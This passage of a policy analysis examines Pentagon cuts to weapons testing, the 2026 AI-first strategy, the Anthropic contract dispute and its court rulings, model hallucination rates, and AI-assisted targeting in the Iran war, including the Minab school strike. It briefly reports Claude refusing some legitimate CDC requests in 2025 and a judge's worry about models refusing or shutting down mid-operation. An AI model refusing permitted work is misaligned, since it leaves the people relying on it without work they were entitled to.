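Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development and that trials exist to find them. This answer is reasonable but limited. A boat that stops off California gives engineers something to fix, and a company that never reported a failure would probably be running easy tests. A failed prototype should not be held against its maker in the same way as a weapon that fails in combat.

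But showing that a fault has been fixed takes more testing than finding it. One trial is enough to expose a bad fault, but by the 3/*n* rule, even 30 clean trials after the repair would not rule out a failure rate of about one in ten. A company trying to win a contract, or a service trying to meet a deadline, is poorly placed to decide alone when the repair is good enough, and Congress gave that job to the testing office. Hegseth's cut cannot be blamed for the failures, since these systems were already in development when he ordered it and the May exercise took place that same month.

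Not all of these failures show brittleness, either. A boat that stalls because two programs fail to communicate may have an ordinary bug that would appear in any waters. The guidance system that failed under jamming is a clearer case of brittleness, because an opponent can create those conditions at will.

### Proposals to modernise testing

Schmidt and Guertin did not simply want the old office back. Just over three months after the order, in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they argued that the old way of testing could not keep up with weekly updates, however many people did it. Their 2026 paper turns this into five recommendations:

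- Build detailed simulations of weapons, and connect them so that testers can try a whole network of sensors and launchers together.
- Run automated tests whenever developers change the code, and release updates to a few units in a form they can undo.
- Use AI to invent difficult test cases, imitate enemy jamming and search the results for anomalies.
- Hire and train testers who understand both software and combat.
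- Keep the testing office independent, and have Congress make programmes set aside enough time and money for operational tests, even if this delays fielding.

The most obvious attraction of a simulator is that it can run 3,000 trials overnight. But the results apply to the simulated world, and the difference between that world and a real battlefield is itself a distribution shift. For example, the simulator won't include marines under a cardboard box unless its programmers thought of them.

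Schmidt and Guertin describe most tools for automated operational testing as little more than prototypes. Their main example of how hard such tools are to build is the simulator for the F-35 fighter. Its developers underestimated the difficulty, abandoned the first design and started again. The second version worked well and allowed the programme to reach full-rate production, but by the time it was ready the manufacturer had already built more than 1,000 aircraft, so any faults testers found cost more to fix. Schmidt and Guertin warn that if the Pentagon dismisses testers before the tools are ready, it may have neither the testers nor working tools.

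They also dispute that less testing means faster adoption. They argue that commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon if they don't know its limits, and that a thorough test report gives commanders reason to use it where it works. This is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and the history of Maven suggests that commanders under pressure will use software with known weaknesses if it saves enough time.

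The smaller testing office wants many of the same changes. In the annual report, Quade promised to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the manufacturer's own tests, and to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Schmidt and Guertin also want good evidence from development to count towards the operational verdict. Sharing data would avoid repeating trials, which could save a great deal of time because so many are needed. But technical tests can miss faults, as they did with the Javelin missile in the 1990s, when soldiers found one, so pooling the data works only if someone independent can still insist on another trial.

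GAO had pushed in the same direction in December 2025, with 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the services. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, GAO wanted them to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models and collect user feedback throughout. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one, in which GAO asked the Navy to explain in its test plans how it would keep getting user feedback. Eight months later, according to two members of Congress, the department had not carried out any of the recommendations.

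### Congress and the missing reports

Republicans as well as Democrats questioned the cut. In June 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said it would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". The committee asked for the GAO review in its report on the 2026 defence authorisation act. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Section 904 requires the secretary of defence to request enough money each year for the testing office to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for contracts with outside research centres.

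The secretary must request a "sufficient" amount, but much depends on what counts as sufficient, and the same secretary decided that 30 civilians were enough. Responsible Statecraft reports in *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress had also told the office to explain, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

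On 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth urging him to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that GAO's findings showed the department was not meeting section 904. They asked 26 questions and wanted answers by 26 August. Among other things, they asked for the studies behind the order, the criteria for removing programmes from the oversight list, and whether the military services or the defence industry had helped choose which ones. They also asked how the office would measure its success if AI took over some of its staff's duties. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not replied by early December.

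Bill Sponsor's listing of the House version of the 2027 defence authorisation act includes a section on the office's deputy directors. Before the cut, the deputies were senior executives with roughly the standing of a two-star general, which helped them when a military service disliked a finding. After the cut, the office added the deputies' duties to the existing work of lower-ranking action officers.

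Warren and Norcross also complained that on 30 July the testing office had removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Amy Henninger, by then the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Readers now needed a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

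The worry is reasonable in principle. AI makes it much easier to go through thousands of pages, and a list of conditions in which a weapon fails is useful to an enemy as well as to its owner. An opponent who read that a recogniser fails in snow would know when to attack. But the reports were unclassified, and the office can already by law put sensitive findings in a classified version. Foreign intelligence services have also had up to 25 years to download the old reports, so hiding them now mostly affects people who didn't keep copies.

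The removal may also be illegal. POGO (2026) points to one statute that requires an unclassified version of the report with no restrictions on distribution, and another that requires the Pentagon to make reports to Congress public. The removal was not very effective, since POGO could still open the files on 17 August by typing in their addresses, and it has since published its own copies. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, who found it "suspicious" that the Pentagon had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in spending. Murphy is inferring a motive, and the Pentagon's stated reason may be sincere.

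The fiscal 2026 report will matter more than earlier ones because it will cover the office's first full year after the cut. A Pentagon official interviewed by Responsible Statecraft did not say whether it would be made public.

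## The 2026 order to adopt AI faster and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, less than eight months after cutting the testing office, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy, issued under the Pentagon's new name (Department of War, 2026), treats military AI as a race that the fastest side will win. The Pentagon was already demanding that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, drop its own limits on lawful military use, and the strategy extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic refused, partly because it did not think its model was reliable enough to kill without human control.

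### Thirty days from release to use

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion in future purchases. He reasoned that models were improving too quickly for the department to keep using ones that were months or years old.

Thirty days leaves little time for realistic trials. At ten a day, testers could run 300, and by the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about one in 100. Automated tests of written answers run much faster, so the deadline matters less for a program that summarises reports than for one that must work with sensors, radio links and tired soldiers.

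The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. On a plain reading, this power covers the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which is policy rather than law, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

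Hegseth's most quoted judgment is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Brittleness is a different fault from poor alignment, since a recogniser that misses tanks in snow has the right objective but fails to meet it. But testers look for both faults, and they will have less time to find either if the department rushes.

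The strategy also changes officials' incentives. The AI office must report each month on how quickly projects deploy AI and rank them by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. An honest measure of that effect would count mistakes, but Hegseth did not require officials to count them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

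Seven projects are supposed to set the pace for adoption. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, which could help testers if developers don't use all the capacity.

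### The June memorandum

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 does more to address brittleness. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gives agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing it. It also calls for an AI test range and research into reliability.

The memorandum puts equal emphasis on speed. Agencies must give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", and they had the same 120 days to rewrite their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models rapidly. The memorandum does not require agencies to wait for the test methods before purchasing faster. The test range and the research also depend on money from Congress, while cutting a purchasing step costs almost nothing.

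Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this mixture. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) groups the memorandum with an order on AI security signed the same week and concludes that the administration is becoming more careful after placing relatively few restrictions on companies. Klare is right about the text, which is more cautious than the January strategy. But the provisions for speed are easier to carry out, so *Speed Over Caution* is probably a better guide to what agencies will do.

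The memorandum also supported the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed.

### The case for speed

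The argument for haste starts with America's rivals, whom Trump accuses in the memorandum of building military AI with little regard for human oversight. If China fields a working system first, American troops could die for lack of one, and those deaths would not appear in any test report. Emil Michael, the under secretary who leads the Pentagon's research and engineering and set up the Barrier Removal Board, thinks the department's past failing was using too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

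Delay can cost lives even without a rival. Testing a system before fielding it saves lives overall only if:

deaths that the testing prevents > lives the system would save each month × months of delay

Suppose software for finding enemy rocket launchers would save ten lives a month, and fully testing it takes six months. The tests are then worth the wait only if they expose faults that would have killed more than 60 people. Faults that deadly are unlikely in a program that schedules truck repairs, but could easily exist in one that helps an officer decide on 80 targets an hour.

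Developers also learn things from use that they would never learn from tests, as Maven's first week in the Middle East and Cummings's study of self-driving crashes showed. Hegseth wants operators to report problems within days and developers to update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. This is the strongest part of the strategy, because it would let developers find and repair brittleness that tests miss.

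But learning by use works only if someone finds out which outputs were wrong. A driver notices when a car brakes for no reason, but an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong building may never learn of the mistake, and the software will record the strike as a success.

The argument that rivals' progress justifies faster adoption also has a weak point. That progress makes a working system more valuable, but a capable enemy will look for weaknesses in a brittle one, which makes it more dangerous to use. If the Pentagon adopts models within a month of their public release, an enemy can buy access to much the same model and practise attacking it, as researchers had done with image recognisers by 2016. Tuning a model for military use may make this harder, but probably would not prevent it.

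The inequality also suggests that the department shouldn't adopt AI at the same speed for every use. The critics mostly want slower adoption where mistakes can kill people, not a general halt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending Directive 3000.09 to targeting software, while Schmidt, Guertin and Plummer want Congress to secure time for testing or require certification. Legislation matters more now because the Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules.

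### A supplier warns about its own product

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) provides the main facts of the Anthropic dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work.

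Anthropic's contract for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Michael from December until early March.

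Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. This objection would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough.

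Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mostly that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government can lawfully buy or collect many scattered records about its citizens, and software that joins them accurately would make this problem worse. He also raised one concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better test results would not address.

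Anthropic's warning about Claude deserves some weight because the company knew more than anyone else about how the model was trained and where it failed, and because it expected the dispute to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It also had other motives, since it markets itself as the careful AI company and would have shared the blame for a massacre. Its evidence was thin. The judge's account of the negotiations includes no failure rate for Claude in a weapon and no test that could have produced one. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it knew little about the conditions in which the model would have to work.

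### The Pentagon's answer

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would have a veto over the department and that other suppliers had not raised concerns like Anthropic's. He called those concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but he did not argue that Claude was reliable enough.

This position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of defence, but neither has comparable power over a company's chief executive. Missile manufacturers do not choose targets. If each supplier added its own conditions, a commander might have to consult several contracts before using a system that combined their products. Michael also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which would be absurd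 in a battle that lasts minutes.

The word "lawful" in the clause Hegseth wanted excludes less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the Pentagon can change the directive or waive parts of it. Under the clause, the Pentagon would have set the standard, judged whether Claude met it and decided on exceptions.

Manufacturers normally tell the armed forces what their products cannot do. An aircraft comes with a maximum speed, and a pilot who exceeds it in an emergency has not broken a contract. A similar arrangement for AI would require the supplier to disclose its failure data and leave the decision to the Pentagon, while independent testers checked the claims of both. That would have met Hegseth's objection to a veto. Anthropic would have needed some confidence in the testers to accept it, and Hegseth had dismissed most of the civilians in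 the office best placed to provide that confidence.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, barring it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that some uses were beyond what current technology "can safely and reliably do".

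At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then banned any commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. The formal designation came on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," referring to the latest draft contract.

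Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced". Anthropic was also calling Claude unreliable, but it feared that the model would make mistakes when it acted alone.

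### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts, and it sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges as reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". US forces were using Maven in that conflict, the war with Iran, and Maven by then relied on Claude for its language functions.

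The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A measure of 2010 against sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses |
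| Is Claude unusually risky? | No riskier than other "black box" models, as the government conceded | The Pentagon could reasonably treat it as a risk |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to a hearing before being punished. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company had no way to access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had also kept discussing a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, for sensitive work, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

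Her answer to Michael's point about degradation is correct but easy to misread. Installed copies of Claude are static, so they do not change by themselves or in response to new data. But a static model can still become less accurate through distribution shift, for example if the enemy repaints its trucks. Michael was wrong about the mechanism but right that accuracy can fall after installation. Every supplier's model carries the same risk.

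Lin also noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. The government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss hidden faults. One possible explanation is that testers can only imitate the tasks they think of, but this would have supported Anthropic's caution about autonomous weapons at least as well as the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic.

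*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

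Katsas's worry is also about reliability, because refusing a legitimate request is a failure, just as giving a wrong answer is. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a remedy. Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard records risk scores but cannot intervene. Claude Gov could still refuse a request because of its training, but testers could look for such refusals in advance.

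At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude is excluded for being unpredictable, there is reason to examine its replacement for the same problem. The court did not have to consider this because only Anthropic's designation was before it.

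Both courts were deciding how far a secretary of defence may go against a supplier. Neither decided how often Claude makes mistakes, or how reliable a model must be before it may select and attack people, so we can learn very little about the model from a win for either side. Lin had written in March that disputes over autonomous weapons and surveillance were "not for this Court to answer", according to the Cato Institute. Cato, a libertarian think tank, agrees with her and wants Congress to settle these disputes.

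### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats. Former officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, support a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

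In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample. As far as the public record shows, the court had not decided by early December. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

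The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Its chief technology officer confirmed in Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) that it had moved 90% of the work by 10 September. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes early deployments of other companies' models, tuned for military use.

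Changing suppliers this fast creates a testing problem, because evidence that Claude handled a task well does not carry over to another model, and instructions that staff refined for Claude may produce different results with a different one. The Pentagon has published no comparison of the replacements with Claude on military work. It may have made one in secret, but outsiders can't tell whether the new models are more reliable or the Pentagon only gained a more accommodating supplier.

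### Reliability in late 2026

Amodei's warning in January was about the Claude of that time, and it may be out of date. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates, which measure guessing on factual questions, offer one check. The firm's figures from October and November 2026 vary enormously:

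| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

To get the share of all questions that draw a false answer, multiply the rate by the proportion the model cannot answer correctly:

false answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

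Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would give false answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 and reply "I don't know" to the other 16. At 4%, the second would give one or two false answers and reply "I don't know" to about 38. An intelligence officer would much rather have the second, even though both answer the same number correctly.

The low figures weaken any claim that language models must bluff, and a buyer who cares about bluffing can now choose a model that rarely does it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have high figures even though they are among the most capable models available, which suggests that general ability does not cure the problem.

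But a quiz about facts is a poor substitute for a weapons trial, because it includes no smoke, jamming or decoys, and nobody is trying to deceive the model. Declining to answer also has different consequences in combat. A weapon that holds fire when uncertain may spare a civilian vehicle, but it may also let an incoming missile through. A low hallucination rate would therefore be good for decisions about whether to fire on a vehicle, but possibly bad for missile defense.

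The more relevant evidence from 2026 is not reassuring, though it covers only some of the tasks military AI would perform. Recognition systems still lose much of their accuracy in new landscapes, and language models still give inconsistent answers about nuclear escalation. Neither result shows whether the best current model would fail in a given weapon, which only trials of that weapon could establish.

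Judging by the public evidence, Amodei's narrow claim that nobody has shown a language model to be reliable enough to select and attack people on its own still holds. The stronger claim that no current model could do it would need support from trials, and Anthropic has not published any either.

The hallucination figures are also relevant to the 30-day rule. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59%, up from 51% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The test settings may have differed, and the newer model may well be better at most other things. But an office that replaced the old model within a month, assuming the latest was the most dependable, could have ended up with one that guesses more often.

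## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But Claude was still part of Maven, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the model in the opening strikes. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

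### What the software proposed and what people approved

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could ask Maven for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggested which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. After a strike, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

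People approved the strikes, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. But the person who approves a strike usually judges the site from records on a screen.

The Pentagon's figures for the time saved are hard to reconcile. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but he also put the change at "from weeks to hours". The two phrases may describe different steps, such as searching the data and coordinating an attack. Stanley gave no error rate and did not mention civilian casualties. He considered it settled that the system worked and wanted to extend it to more than three million users.

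### The pace of the campaign

Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and the total after 38 days was about 13,000. After the first day, the average therefore fell to about 450 a day for the next ten days and under 280 a day for the rest. These rates are rough because some sources count targets and others count strikes, and one target can take several strikes.

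A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This does not mean that somebody spent 86 seconds on each, because reviewers can work in parallel:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ (targets per day × reviews per target)

The table is based on the assumptions that each target gets one review and that reviewers are on duty for all 1,440 minutes of the day. The last row uses 5,000 targets a day, the programme's later speed according to Manson's book on Maven.

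| Targets per day | One every | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (38-day average) | 4 min 13 s | 42 min | 84 min | 7 hours |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 s | 14 min | 29 min | 2 hours 24 min |
| 5,000 | 17 s | 3 min | 6 min | 29 min |

The figure of 20 people is only an illustration, though it matches the size of the Maven cell in the assessment CSIS quoted. The 2003 cell of 2,000 people could have given each of the thousand targets 48 hours of staff time. Keeping 20 people on duty day and night would take at least 40 staff, and if two people had to check every target separately, each check could last only about 14 minutes instead of 29.

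The real figure could be far from any of these. Armed forces prepare target lists long before a war, and staff may have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks or years earlier. If 20 people had spent eight hours a day on the list for two weeks, each target would have had more than two hours. To work out the true review time, an outsider would need to know:

- how many people were reviewing targets in each shift, and how many had to approve each one;
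- how many of the thousand targets came from existing lists, and when someone had last checked them;
- how many proposals the reviewers rejected;
- how the time varied between targets, since an average of 29 minutes could combine three hours on a bunker with 20 seconds on a radar station;
- what the reviewers looked at, and in particular whether they had recent images.

Maven's logs probably contain much of this, but the Pentagon has not published it. The last item may matter most, because a reviewer could study an outdated record for half an hour and miss a mistake that they might see within a minute in a current satellite photograph.

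### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that a US attack had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including at least 26 staff members, and 95 people wounded. A letter from 25 Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites at least 175 dead, which the senators believe would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

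The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes satellite images that show new walls between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school itself was on an American target list. According to later accounts, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

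In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. They said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

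These claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Main basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Preliminary military finding; UN mission | Well established |
| The targeting data were out of date | Preliminary finding; several later accounts | Strong, though the full report is unpublished |
| An analyst saw the change in 2019 | Press accounts of the investigation | Fairly strong; no document is public |
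| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources to CNN | Alleged |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Anonymous people involved in the internal review, to Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Claude chose the school | Speculation prompted by the Anthropic dispute | No public evidence |

### The Pentagon's account

The Pentagon has said very little officially. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation, which an officer from outside Central Command would lead. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), Cooper told a House committee in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". That could explain why planners wanted to attack the area, but not why they aimed at the school. A school next to a base is still a civilian building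 unless someone uses it for military purposes.

Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know who was responsible, and then promised to accept the investigation's result, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. By July he doubted there could be "a conclusive report". He conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but also suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

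The investigating officer delivered a first version of the report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant images and other evidence again. One source called this "damage control". A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the last stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why commanders still bombing Iran could not see the interviews, which Cohen's sources believed could have helped them avoid similar errors.

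### How much AI had to do with it

Officials told the *Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. Semafor's sources agreed. So did Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge, who told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given. The United States had made this kind of mistake before it had Maven. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after databases had failed to record the embassy's move. An intelligence officer had doubted the target but did not manage to stop that strike either.

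Bloomberg's investigation in September gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven used the false record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Some reactions went much further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, blames AI in its headline but also lists old intelligence and staff cuts in its text. It also relays Bloomberg's claim that Maven did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though some staff had expected it to.

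This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which the warnings appeared and commanders bypassed them. The accounts could both be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven, or if they were general notices that a file was old when the staff needed a notice that this site looked like a school. The commanders are mostly at fault if a clear warning was on the screen, but if the staff relied on a check that Maven did not perform, whoever trained them or described the software to them shares the fault.

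Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That position is harder to accept for a program that recommends bombing targets than it would be for a map.

Minab is therefore not a clear example of brittleness, because according to the published accounts, Maven worked as its makers intended when given a false record. Maven's earlier accuracy figures have little bearing on the case either, since nobody has reported that its image recognition mistook the school for a base.

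Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon, not the use of AI in targeting. That is right about the immediate cause, but speed makes errors already in target records more dangerous. If one record in 1,000 were as wrong as Minab's, a campaign against 100 targets would probably hit no wrongly recorded sites, while one against 13,000 would hit about 13. A fast campaign also leaves less time to find these errors before the strikes.

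Hegseth had also drastically reduced a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. One specialist could not have examined a thousand targets in a day, but even a small team might have checked the sites nearest to homes and schools against recent photographs.

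### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond when a machine's advice is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew it. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without it. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

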